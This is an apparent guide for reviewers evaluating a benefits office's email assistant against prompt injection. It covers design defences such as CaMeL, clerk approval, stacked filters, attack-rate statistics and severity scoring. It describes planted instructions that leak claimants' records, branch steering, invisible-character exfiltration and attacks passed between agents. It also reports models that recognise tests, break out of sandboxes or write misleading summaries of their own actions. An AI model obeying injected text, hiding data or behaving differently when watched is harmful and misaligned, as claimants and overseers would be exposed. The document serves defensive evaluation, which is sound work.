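The restriction works only if the office correctly identifies who is writing. Anyone can type a claimant's address in an email's "From" line. Mail servers can check whether a message came from the provider it names, but not who was using the account. For replies with personal details, the office could have claimants log in to its website and read the answer there. It also needs rules for couples who share an address and for advisers who represent many claimants. An adviser should have to pick one client per session, because otherwise a planted instruction in one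 client's letter could expose the other clients' information.

The reviewers can test the restriction by replacing the language model with a simple program that calls every available function with hostile inputs. The program requests another case by number, searches for a common surname and tries to add a second recipient. This shows what a completely hijacked model could do, without the reviewers having to find wording that hijacks it. If a request succeeds, the contractor can correct the code and run the same test again.

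Some attacks remain possible. A letter in the claimant's own file may still cause the assistant to give her false advice, and someone who has taken over her account can still read her record.

### How CaMeL works

The lookup restriction suits an assistant with one narrow job. An assistant that handles varied requests with many tools needs a more general design, such as CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). CaMeL builds on Simon Willison's idea of using two language models, one that plans the actions without ever reading untrusted text and another that reads the text but can't act.

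Suppose a clerk asks the system to use a claimant's case record to answer her email. The planning model receives this request and descriptions of the tools, but not the email. It writes a short program that fetches the email and the case record, finds the question, drafts an answer and sends it to the claimant. Instructions hidden in the email therefore can't add a step to the program.

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program. When a step involves understanding language, such as finding the question, the interpreter gives the text to the second model and stores the result as a value that the program can use but the planning model can't access.

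The interpreter also attaches tags to each value. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that these record where the value came from and who may read it. The interpreter tracks which values went into which others, so it can detect that a draft contains information from the case record. Before each action, it checks the tags against the system's rules. One rule might forbid sending anything from a case record to an address that isn't in that record. If an attacker tricks the second model into supplying a different address, the interpreter blocks the email.

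All this depends on a trusted request. If the contractor passed the claimant's email to the planning model as the request, the claimant would in effect write the plan. When strangers can write to the inbox, the request has to come from the office, perhaps as a fixed instruction for each type of enquiry. The planning model also relies on the tool descriptions, which is another reason to check them.

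### CaMeL's results, costs and gaps

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL in systems where one agent delegates work to several others. (One of them, Ilia Shumailov, also helped design CaMeL.) They ran 949 attack cases on each of five models. Protecting each agent with CaMeL reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%, and GPT-4.1's from 36.1% to 0.5%. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, but the researchers warn that stronger, adaptive attacks might succeed. They used CaMeL without any rules about data, so the results reflect only its protection of the plan.

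All the remaining successful attacks exploited the handover between agents. In a separate demonstration, a user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. Someone had planted an instruction in the applicant database. The first agent copied it into the summary as data, then included the summary in its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent's planning model read the planted text as part of its task and added an email to an outside address. The researchers also built a version that passes instructions and data between agents separately, and no attack succeeded against it. If the contractor splits the office's assistant into several agents, the reviewers should check what each one passes on.

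CaMeL also makes agents less useful. On 112 tasks in managing industrial equipment, it lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Most failures occurred because the model had to commit to a plan before seeing the data. For example, if a claimant's email concerns two claims, the plan may have no step for the second.

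Even with CaMeL, an attacker can falsify a value without changing the plan, so a claimant might still receive a wrong deadline. An attacker can also influence which of the program's existing steps run. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this "branch steering" and demonstrates it with fake buttons that trick an agent into taking a dangerous but permitted action. At the benefits office, an attacker might disguise a letter as an appeal to get the wider access that the program gives appeals.

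A program's choice between steps can also leak information. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives a formal example. Suppose the program sends one standard letter if a confidential note mentions suspected fraud, and another if it doesn't. Neither letter includes text from the note, so the tags may not mark either one as confidential. But anyone who knows both letters can tell from the one sent whether the note mentions suspected fraud.

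### Other designs

CaMeL is a version of one of the six design patterns that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe. All six follow the principle that untrusted text must not be able to trigger a harmful action once a model has read it.

| Pattern | Possible use at the benefits office | What an attacker might still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks one of several standard answers | Get the wrong answer chosen |
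| Plan, then execute | The model lists its steps before opening an attachment | Change the content of the reply |
| Map-reduce | A separate copy of the model reads each attachment and may only report whether it is a payslip | Get that attachment mislabelled |
| Dual LLM | One model uses the tools and another reads the email | Falsify text that goes into the reply |
| Code, then execute (as in CaMeL) | The model writes a program before anyone opens the email | Falsify values or steer between existing steps |
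| Context minimisation | The software turns a question into a database query, then deletes the question before the model writes the answer | Distort the query |

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues support the patterns with ten worked examples, not measurements. They expect an email assistant to lose little usefulness, since an incoming email should rarely determine which steps the assistant takes. Peters-Gill and colleagues, however, found a substantial loss of usefulness on tasks that included email. In their tests, the model had to write a new program for each request, whereas the contractor could write the program once and test it thoroughly, because the benefits office gets much the same enquiries every day. An action selector would be enough for general questions. For questions about a case, the office could combine the dual-LLM pattern with the restricted lookup.

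Reviewers should check whether a product "based on CaMeL" includes the whole design. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a simplified version that checked an agent's commands against rules based only on the user's request, and found no clear reduction in successful attacks. Progent, another tool that restricts agents' actions, also brought no clear improvement and reduced completed tasks by 64% to 75% on three of four models. The researchers tested their adaptations of both tools, so these results don't refute the original designs.

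### When a clerk's approval helps

A clerk who approves each reply can stop an attack if something looks wrong and the clerk is still paying attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers did coding tasks with an AI agent that asked permission to run commands. In each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. About 17% refused when it came early in a session, and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests.

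Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. The company was promoting the check as a replacement for manual approval, and the testers had no project of their own to protect, so clerks might do better. But the decline within a session should concern any office where a clerk approves hundreds of replies a day.

People make better approval decisions when they can see more than an agent's next action. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers approved or denied an agent's requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one example, the user allowed the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent asked to send a file made from the raw invoices. The file name and recipient looked normal.

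| What the volunteers saw | Forbidden requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Short description of the next action | 55.0% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the relevant steps linked and their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 33.2 seconds |

Only 20 people used each display, so the difference between the last two could be due to chance. Volunteers with more information also approved slightly fewer legitimate requests. Even with the shortest description, the volunteers caught far more than Anthropic's testers did, perhaps because half of the requests they saw were bad. A clerk who sees one attack in 10,000 emails has much less reason to look closely.

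Fewer approval requests may not make people more careful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people supervise a simulated assistant that sometimes exceeded its task, for example by buying travel insurance. Some participants decided on every action, while others first set rules for four types of action. The rules cut the number of requests from 18 to about 11, but people who used them blocked about 20 percentage points less of the unwanted behaviour. They had chosen "ask" for 81% of their rules, and then approved two thirds of the unwanted actions they were asked about. Nobody was attacking the assistant, so the study doesn't measure protection against prompt injection. It still suggests that the office should forbid some actions, such as emailing a complete case file, instead of leaving each decision to a clerk.

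The clerk can't see some attacks. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant that hides stolen data in a draft as characters that don't appear on screen. The contractor's code should remove such characters, block outside images and send exactly the text the clerk approved. It should also show the clerk the real recipient and the records the assistant used, since a hijacked model could write a misleading summary. Approval is most useful for rare actions the office can't undo. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests stronger warnings or extra confirmation for such actions.

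### Why stacked filters miss the same attacks

If two filters each miss 10% of attacks, a supplier may claim that together they miss only 1%. That is true only if their mistakes are independent. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested this on 560 agent actions that a filter should block:

| Pair of filters | Missed by each alone | Expected joint misses if independent | Actual joint misses |
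|---|---|---|---|
| Two language models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Fixed text rules and a language model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Yang converts these results into an equivalent number of independent filters by dividing the logarithm of the joint miss rate by the logarithm of the filters' geometric mean miss rate. For the two language models, this is ln 0.052 / ln 0.105, or about 1.3, so the second model added only about a third of what an independent filter would have. The rules and the language model together were equivalent to about 2.1 independent filters. Using language models from different suppliers brought no clear advantage. Yang could not tell how many of the shared misses came from a weakness the models had in common and how many came from actions that were hard for all of them to judge.

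Combining rules with a language model is therefore sensible, but the rules have to suit the system. On a set of cases from a field they were not written for, the rules missed 52.9% of the harmful actions. The study did not include attacks adapted to the filters, and such attacks might get past both.

Filters often refer decisions to a person, and counting every referral as a catch may also make a filter look better than it is. One of Yang's models missed 1.4% of harmful actions when counted this way, but 9.8% if no referrals counted as catches. The true figure at the benefits office would depend on how many of the referred emails the clerks stopped.

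Filters can also interfere with each other. *The Price of Safety* (2026) combined four defences against poisoned memory, and one of them lost access to the memory and failed on every question. The researchers noticed because the program crashed, but a silent failure could have looked like a valid result. Reviewers should send each attack through the complete system and record every filter's decision to see which attacks all the filters miss.

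### Logs and the evidence to ask for

Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that logs an agent's actual tool calls and traces which files went into others. It caught 86% of multi-step violations, but only 64% when part of the record was missing. When the monitor could also block actions, one agent carried out forbidden actions in 6 of 120 attacked runs instead of 52. The number of legitimate tasks completed fell only from 104 to 100 out of 120. These tests used small models and scripted scenarios.

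At the benefits office, the mail server and the database should keep logs that the assistant can't alter. The reviewers can then run a test attack without warning the staff and see whether anyone notices. They can also check whether the logs show which record the assistant opened and where the information went.

The reviewers should ask for evidence that each safeguard works in this system:

| Safeguard | Evidence to ask for |
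|---|---|
| Model training | Results of adaptive attacks on the exact model version, and logs showing which version answers |
| Input filters | Missed attacks and false alarms on benefits emails, for each filter and for all of them together |
| Minimal permissions | A list taken from the live account settings, and failed attempts to exceed them |
| Restricted lookup | The code, and a test in which a program in place of the model requests other people's records |
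| Separation of plan and data | A diagram of which models read untrusted text, the rules for each action, and the share of ordinary tasks the system still completes |
| Isolation | Records of blocked attempts to reach the internet and other city systems |
| Clerk's approval | The share of planted bad drafts that clerks reject, including late in a normal shift |
| Logs and alerts | A complete trace of a test attack, and the time until somebody responded |

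The version logs matter because a supplier may not always provide the model the customer requested. In 50 of 112 batches sent to one of Yang's models, the responses came from a different version.

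## Measuring how often attacks succeed

Suppose the reviewers test the benefits office's assistant before the contractor restricts record lookups. They attack it in 12 scenarios, with 50 attempts in each. Six of the 600 attempts succeed, all in the scenario where a stranger uses an email to try to make the assistant disclose another claimant's record. The director wants to know how likely a real attacker is to succeed, and the answer depends heavily on how the reviewers count.

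### Success per attempt and per scenario

The attack success rate is the number of successful attempts divided by the total number of attempts, here 6 out of 600, or 1%. Reviewers can also count the scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded, here 1 out of 12, or about 8%. That share depends on how many attempts the testers make, because further attempts can raise it but can't lower it. In the one scenario where attacks worked, 6 out of 50 attempts succeeded, or 12%. The director needs both this 12% and the overall 1%, because the overall rate hides the weakness in that scenario.

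She also needs to know what the reviewers counted as an attempt. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, the paper on Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) counted every time a participant tried an attack. Participants saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit the attack for judging, and they submitted only about a quarter of their attempts. The 8,648 successes were 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of submissions. The researchers removed exact duplicates, so a participant who sent the same text to the same model twice in one scenario added only one attempt. The office's reviewers repeat each text on purpose to see how reliably it works, so they should report how many different texts they used and how often they repeated each one.

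### The chance of at least one success

An attacker who can send many emails needs only one to work. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. The chance that k independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt independently has a 0.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts is 1 − 0.995^200, or about 63%. Attackers would average one success in 200 attempts, but the chance is below 100% because some would succeed two or three times and others not at all.

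In the scenario with the 12% rate, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.88^20, or about 92%. The 12% is uncertain because it comes from only 50 attempts. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 4.5% to 24%, so the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts could be anywhere from 60% to nearly 100%. The difference hardly matters to the director, because a determined stranger would probably get someone's record within a few days in either case.

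The formula assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, and neither is quite true. A model often responds similarly to the same text. In the extreme case, where an email either always works or never does, sending it 200 times provides no more information than sending it once.

Attackers' odds can also improve as they learn which methods work. In the Arena, successes against several models came faster between about 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because participants had found an effective method and were reusing it. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. An attacker might therefore need hundreds of emails to find one that works, but only one or two more to steal the next record. The odds can also fall, for instance if a clerk notices the strange emails and blocks the sender.

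### Scenarios of unequal difficulty

The formula also goes wrong when p is an average over easy and hard scenarios. With the office's overall rate of 1%, it gives an 18% chance of at least one success in 20 attempts. Suppose an attacker picks one of the 12 scenarios at random and makes all 20 attempts there. He has a 1 in 12 chance of picking the weak one, where he has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. If we assume for simplicity that attacks never work in the other scenarios, his overall chance is about 8%. The formula overstates it because the successes are concentrated in one scenario, where a second or third success doesn't raise his chance of getting at least one.

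The same 18% average is far too low for an attacker who knows which scenario is weak, because that attacker has a 92% chance of success. It is also too low for an attacker who tries all 12 scenarios 20 times each, because those attempts will include the weak one.

Published results show the same flattening. The table compares figures from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, VentureBeat and Schneier with what the formula would predict from the success rate on one attempt:

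| Model | Success within 1 attempt | Success within more attempts | Prediction of the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a graphical interface without safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | almost 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3% |

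For Opus 4.5, the formula's prediction is close at 10 attempts but far too high at 100, probably because the attacks have already succeeded in most of the easy scenarios and the rest are much harder. Correlated attempts would also make the success rate rise more slowly, and we can't separate the two causes from these figures alone. CAISI's older experiment fits the same pattern. Its average success rate was 57% with one attempt, and the formula predicts almost 100% with 25, but the measured rate was only 80%.

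The Arena allows a rougher check. Participants made about 12,000 attempts against Opus 4.5, or roughly 324 for each of the 37 scenarios that counted. At a 0.5% success rate per attempt, the formula predicts at least one success in about 30 scenarios, assuming all were equally difficult and received the same number of attempts. Participants succeeded in 13. They were free to choose their scenarios, so an uneven spread of attempts may explain some of the shortfall.

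Yet the total number of successes against each model kept rising roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. These findings are compatible because the total includes repeated successes in scenarios that participants had already broken. The continued rise does show that attackers weren't running out of attacks that worked.

The office's reviewers can avoid relying on the formula by reporting how many scenarios they broke within 1, 10 and 50 attempts. If the number is still rising at 50, they stopped too early to know how many scenarios a patient attacker could break.

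### What a test without successes shows

In 11 of the 12 scenarios, all 50 attempts failed, but the true success rate could still be above zero. If each attempt had a 2% chance of succeeding, all 50 would fail more than a third of the time.

If n independent attempts all fail, the rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on the success rate at about 3/n. If the true success rate, p, were higher than this limit, all n attempts would fail less than 5% of the time. The 3 comes from setting the chance that every attempt fails, (1 − p)^n, equal to 5%, which for small p makes p times n about 3.

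Each of the 11 scenarios therefore has an upper limit of about 6%. Each limit has a 5% risk of being too low, so the reviewers need a looser limit of about 10% to be 95% confident about all 11 scenarios at once. They could also pool the 550 failed attempts to get a limit of about 0.5%, but this applies only to the average over the 11 scenarios, which can be low even if attacks succeed much more often in one of them.

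The contractor now restricts record lookups, and the reviewers make 300 further attempts in the scenario that failed. None succeeds, so the upper limit on the success rate in that scenario is about 1%. A retest of only 20 attempts would have been less convincing, because the reviewers would have had an 8% chance of seeing no success even if the restriction had done nothing and the rate were still 12%.

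A small upper limit per attempt can still leave an attacker with good odds:

| Failed test attempts, with no successes | Upper limit per attempt | Upper limit for an attacker who tries 20 times |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 70% |
| 300 | 1% | 18% |
| 6,000 | 0.05% | 1% |

These are upper limits, and the true chances may be much lower. But the office would need about 6,000 attempts, all unsuccessful, to show with 95% confidence that the chance of at least one of 20 emails succeeding is no more than 1%. For the disclosure of case records, it takes less testing to rely on the test in which a simple program replaces the model, because its result doesn't depend on how often someone could get the model to make a forbidden request.

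The rule of three also requires independent attempts. If the reviewers wrote 10 emails and sent each 30 times, and the assistant always reacted to each email in the same way, the 300 attempts would amount to only 10. The upper limit would then be about 26%. (With so few attempts, the exact calculation gives a slightly lower limit than 3/n.)

More importantly, the limit covers only attacks like those the reviewers tried. The published attack succeeded 11% of the time in CAISI's tests, and repeating it thousands of times would not have shown that new attacks would reach 81%. After the restriction goes in, the reviewers should therefore write new attacks aimed at it. For example, an attack might try to get the assistant to treat the sender as an adviser who represents the other claimant.

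The same caution applies to Anthropic's browser test of Opus 5, reported by The Decoder, in which every attack failed in all 129 scenarios. If these scenarios were a random sample of the situations a browser agent encounters, attacks could succeed in at most about 2.3% of situations, for attackers with the same skill and time as Anthropic's. That is an excellent result, but an agent that visits thousands of pages may still encounter a situation where an attack could succeed.

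### Errors by automated judges

All these calculations assume that the reviewers know which attempts succeeded. When a language model judges the results, it will miss some successes and count some failures as successes. If attacks rarely work, counting failures as successes matters more.

Suppose 5 of 1,000 attacks succeed, and the judge misses 20% of successes and wrongly flags 1% of failures. It finds 4 of the 5 successes but also flags about 10 of the 995 failures, so most of the reported successes are false. The measured success rate is 1.4%, almost three times the true rate, which makes a strong system look worse than it is. The same judge can make a weak system look better than it is. If half the attacks succeed, it reports a rate of about 40%.

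In general, if m is the share of successes the judge misses and f the share of failures it wrongly flags, the measured rate is p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f. Reviewers who know m and f can work backwards to p:

p = (measured rate − f) / (1 − m − f)

In the example, this is (1.4% − 1%) / 0.79, or 0.5%. But the result is very sensitive to small changes in f, and few reviewers know their judge's error rates that precisely. If f were 0.5%, the same measured rate would imply a true rate of 1.1%, and if f were 1.4%, it would imply that no attack had worked.

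The Arena combined two kinds of judge. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model scored the visible reply from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, such as whether it concealed the attack. To pass, the reply had to score above 7 on every criterion. Dziemian and colleagues chose this threshold from experience with earlier competitions and did not tune it on their own data. A different threshold would have changed the published rates. Most scenarios used both judges, seven used only the program, and two used only the language model.

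Checking every reported success by hand removes the false alarms, but missed successes are harder to find because they lie among hundreds of apparent failures. If a reviewer reads a random 300 of these failures and finds no missed successes, then by the rule of three up to 1% of the failures could still be missed successes, which could be twice the success rate in the example.

The program that searches outgoing messages for planted details avoids most false alarms about leaked records, but it might miss a case number that the assistant spelled out in words or split between two lines. Before the tests, the reviewers can write some leaks like these and check whether the program catches them.

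### Injection figures in system cards

Before testing anything, the office will probably read the suppliers' system cards, in which AI developers report the safety tests of their models. The cards often include success rates for prompt injection. These rates have fallen quickly, but they mean different things in different cards.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the share of attacks that the model resisted. Astra resisted 99.99% of direct attacks. For indirect injection, the share rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so the attack success rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. The indirect figure is an average over single queries to the model. If each query had an independent 0.21% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 200 queries would be about 34%, though the true chance depends on how evenly the successes were spread.

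OpenAI tested Astra with GPT-Red and also used the same approach to train it, so Astra may do better against these attacks than against unfamiliar ones. OpenAI addressed this problem in its fixed jailbreak tests by taking half the prompts from an attacker it had kept out of training. It scores longer jailbreak conversations more strictly, passing the model only if it resists every attempt the attacker's budget allows. These jailbreak results don't include the effect of the filters and other safeguards that protect the model in normal use.

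Anthropic's system cards from September 2026 also show progress. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 is the company's most robust model so far on the external injection benchmark. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that Opus 5.5 does about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test. Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as a coding and computer-use agent without the extra safeguards it applies in production.

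#### Why the figures do not compare

The number of attempts explains the gap between two published failure rates for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's own indirect tests found a rate of 3.77%, while Anthropic's card for Opus 5 reports 20.0%. Anthropic's 20.0% is for 15 attempts, and its figure for a single attempt is 3.1%, slightly lower than OpenAI's. The two companies used different attacks, so the close match may be a coincidence, but there is no sign of a large disagreement.

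Safeguards can substantially change how often attacks succeed. VentureBeat reports that an adaptive attacker succeeded in 7.03% of single attempts against Claude Opus 4.8 in a coding environment without Anthropic's safeguards, and in 2.09% with them. For Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface, safeguards reduced the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. An office that buys a model through a contractor should check whether it will get the same safeguards, since some may be included only in the developer's own products.

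Attack success rates also depend on the setting. All 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 failed in a coding environment, but 17.8% of single attempts succeeded in the graphical interface. In the Arena, attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 16.2% of the time when it operated a computer and 8.9% of the time when it called tools directly. The benefits assistant reads email and calls tools, so a good result for a coding agent is weak evidence that the assistant would resist attacks.

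In the coding figures, attacks succeeded more often against Opus 4.8 than against Opus 4.6. Anthropic's models may have become easier to attack, or the attacker or the environment may have changed. Developers also replace tests that have become too easy. OpenAI dropped two older injection tests because recent models had nearly perfect scores. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reports that Anthropic did the same with an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, and that the new one has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. The difference between Opus 4.5's 63% and Opus 5's 2.0% therefore shouldn't be credited entirely to the model.

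Comparisons within one system card are more reliable than comparisons across cards, because the developer usually gives each model the same test. The website hugobowne's summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview reports that single attack attempts in computer use succeeded 0.43% of the time against Mythos Preview and 17.8% against Opus 4.6. In a browser, attackers succeeded in 1 of 148 environments with Mythos Preview and about 80% with Opus 4.6. Differences this large are unlikely to come from chance or small judging errors.

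It helps to know where the attacks came from. After the Arena, Gray Swan gave each participating developer the attacks on its models so that the developer could improve the models. If a developer trains on these attacks, its next model may do better on a similar benchmark without improving as much against new methods of attack.

Some results for Google's models come from tests that Google didn't run alone. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 attacks that had each succeeded against at least one model in the Arena. The attacks worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro and 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5. The 45% is much higher than the 8.5% success rate against Gemini 2.5 Pro in the competition because the set excluded attacks that had failed. The set also included attacks that participants had developed against Gemini 2.5 Pro but none developed against Gemini 3 Pro, so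 the improvement between the two is probably smaller than it looks. Both Gemini models date from 2025.

A system card's summary may be more favourable than its detailed results. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* points out that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injection, and that the card gave this little prominence under a reassuring headline. The analysis also found similar declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. On the benchmark that Schneier quotes, however, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.6% of the time against Mythos 5, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8. Whether a model has improved can depend on the test and the earlier model used for comparison.

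A newer difficulty for tests of every kind is that a model may recognise it is being tested. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic's next models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, remarked more often than its other recent models that they might be in a test. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. A model that recognises a test might be more careful than usual, or it might follow a harmful instruction because it treats the consequences as unreal. The office's reviewers can make their emails and invented case files look as ordinary as possible. Where the supplier makes the model's reasoning available, they can also search the logs for remarks about being tested and compare the attack success rate in those runs with the rate in the rest.

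## From findings to an approval decision

A 12% success rate for an attack in testing isn't enough for the director to decide whether to let the assistant go live, because it doesn't measure how bad the result would be. The reviewers therefore rate each finding by its consequences as well as its frequency, and compare the results with the acceptance criteria the office wrote before testing.

### Rating a finding

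To rate a finding, the reviewers ask who could exploit the weakness, how easily, what harm would follow, whether anyone could undo it, and how soon somebody would notice. Here are three findings from the benefits office, as they stood before the contractor repaired anything:

| | Stranger obtains a claimant's record | Planted letter causes a wrong deadline | Huge attachments block the inbox |
|---|---|---|---|
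| Who | Anyone with an email address | Someone whose letters go into the claimant's file | Anyone with an email address |
| How easily | 6 of 50 attempts | None of 50 attempts | Every attempt |
| Harm | A stranger learns the claimant's address and income | The claimant loses a payment | Other claimants wait for hours |
| Can anyone undo it? | No | Usually, by paying late | Yes |
| When would staff notice? | Perhaps never | When the claimant complains | Within an hour |
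| Rating | Critical | High | Medium |

Ranking the findings by success rate would put the blocked inbox first, although it does the least harm. If the claimant in the first finding is hiding from a violent former partner, a single disclosure could put her life at risk. The wrong deadline gets a high rating even though all 50 attempts failed, because the true success rate could still be as high as about 6% and weeks might pass before anyone noticed the error.

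The reviewers should keep the answers next to the rating, so that a contractor who disputes "High" has to say which answer is wrong. They also need to check whether findings are more serious in combination. For example, a leak of case numbers may look minor on its own, but an attacker could use a real case number to make the next email convincing.

Only some odd replies are findings. In its severity ratings for AI flaws, Microsoft (2023) counts an injected instruction as a vulnerability when it makes the model perform a completely different task, but does not count the injection of irrelevant information. The office needs a broader rule, because an attacker can change one date in a reply without making the assistant perform a different task.

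### What CVSS captures and misses

Security staff usually rate software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). An assessor answers fixed questions, such as whether an attacker can work over a network, whether the attacker needs a password or a user's help, and how badly the attack would affect confidentiality, integrity and availability. A formula turns the answers into a score from 0 to 10. In the current version, scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are "High" and scores of 9.0 or higher are "Critical".

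These questions fit part of EchoLeak, the Copilot flaw that let a stranger steal data by email. The record in GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, shows why Microsoft scored it at 9.3 and the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) at 7.5. Both agreed that an attacker could exploit it over a network, with little difficulty and no password, and that the loss of confidentiality was high. Microsoft also judged that the attack reached beyond the vulnerable component and slightly affected data integrity, while NVD judged that it did neither. Changing only the answer about reach would raise NVD's score to 8.6. It is often debatable where an AI assistant ends and the systems around it begin, so such disagreements are likely to recur.

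The score also doesn't account for how often an attack succeeds or how soon anyone would notice it. Assessors can mark an attack's complexity only as low or high, so the benefits office's finding could get the same score whether the attack worked 12% of the time or 0.2%. The Hacker News' *CVSS 4.0 Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023) lists the supplemental metrics added in version 4.0, including Safety, Automatable (whether an attacker can automate the attack) and Recovery. However, the official specification, *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* from FIRST, the non-profit that manages CVSS, says these metrics "do not modify the final score".

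Some of the trouble comes from how people use CVSS. The published number is usually a base score, which describes the worst case on any system. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* strongly recommends that organisations add information about current threats and their own environment, since a leak from a benefits database matters more than one from a list of opening hours. NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics* states that NVD assesses only the base score and warns that CVSS "is not a measure of risk".

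Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, tested whether CVSS and three other scoring systems could distinguish between attacks on language models. They collected 56 attacks of seven types, from jailbreaks to poisoning, and found that the scores varied little. Systems with more general questions separated the attacks better. The evidence is limited because three language models did the scoring and the researchers averaged their answers, which tends to flatten differences. The researchers also checked the method on nine known software flaws, and the models reproduced the official CVSS answers exactly for seven, but those answers were public and the models may have seen them in training.

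### How AIVSS changes the score

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used security guidance, is developing a scoring system for AI agents called AIVSS. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates version 0.8 to 19 March 2026. The idea is that an agent's abilities multiply the harm a flaw can do. An assessor starts with the CVSS 4.0 base score and adds an uplift that fills part of the gap between that score and 10:

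uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (sum of factors / 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS score = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor

The assessor gives the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 point for each of ten factors: autonomy, tools, reliance on natural language, use of context, unpredictable output, opaque decisions, memory, ability to change identity, work with other agents and ability to modify itself. The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if someone has demonstrated it and 0.5 if it is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones.

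One of OWASP's worked cases resembles the benefits office's wrong deadline. An attacker gradually shifts an online assistant's goal over a long series of conversations until it gives inaccurate answers, and the monitoring doesn't detect it. The CVSS score is only 2.1, because the attack is difficult and the direct harm is small. The assistant gets a full point each for language, context, unpredictability, opacity, memory and self-modification, half a point for autonomy and nothing for the other three factors, for a total of 6.5. The uplift is 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97, or about 5.0, which brings the final score to 7.1 and moves the flaw from "Low" to "High".

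OWASP concludes that the remedy in such a case is to restrict the agent, for instance by shortening its memory or adding human oversight, because fixing the underlying flaw would change little. This advice is easier to defend than the numbers, and it is useful for the benefits office, where the assistant's permissions matter more than any one email.

With the same factors and multipliers, any flaw with a CVSS score of 1.8 or more becomes "High", and two flaws 5 points apart on CVSS end up less than 2 points apart on AIVSS. OWASP's ten worked cases cover all four severity bands on CVSS, from one "Low" to three "Critical". On AIVSS, seven are "Critical" and three are "High", so a director still can't tell from the ratings which to address first.

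Strong safeguards can lower an AIVSS score by at most a third, so a flaw at 10.0 never falls below 6.7. OWASP says that agents behave too unpredictably for any safeguard to remove all the risk, but calls the limit provisional and open to review. That limit makes little sense for the benefits office's main finding. If the database refuses every request for another claimant's record, that attack path is gone, and the reviewers would do better to close the finding than to multiply its score by 0.67. Like CVSS, AIVSS also doesn't account for the success rate.

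OWASP tells assessors not to average AIVSS scores and to treat scores within the same band as equal, because a step from 5 to 6 may not mean the same as a step from 9 to 10. But the AIVSS formula adds and multiplies numbers with the same limitation, and it gives a long memory the same weight as control over powerful tools.

Westcott (2026) objects in *AI Risk Scoring Frameworks* that scoring takes expertise few operators have, and that each significant change to the system calls for a new score. He counted 555 releases of OpenAI's coding tool Codex between January and mid-July 2026. If only 3 in 100 changed the risk, an organisation would have had to rescore a single flaw more than 15 times. Westcott's employer sells a different approach to the problem, but his arithmetic is correct. He is wrong that AIVSS can only start from a flaw listed in the public catalogue, since OWASP's own worked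 cases are invented scenarios.

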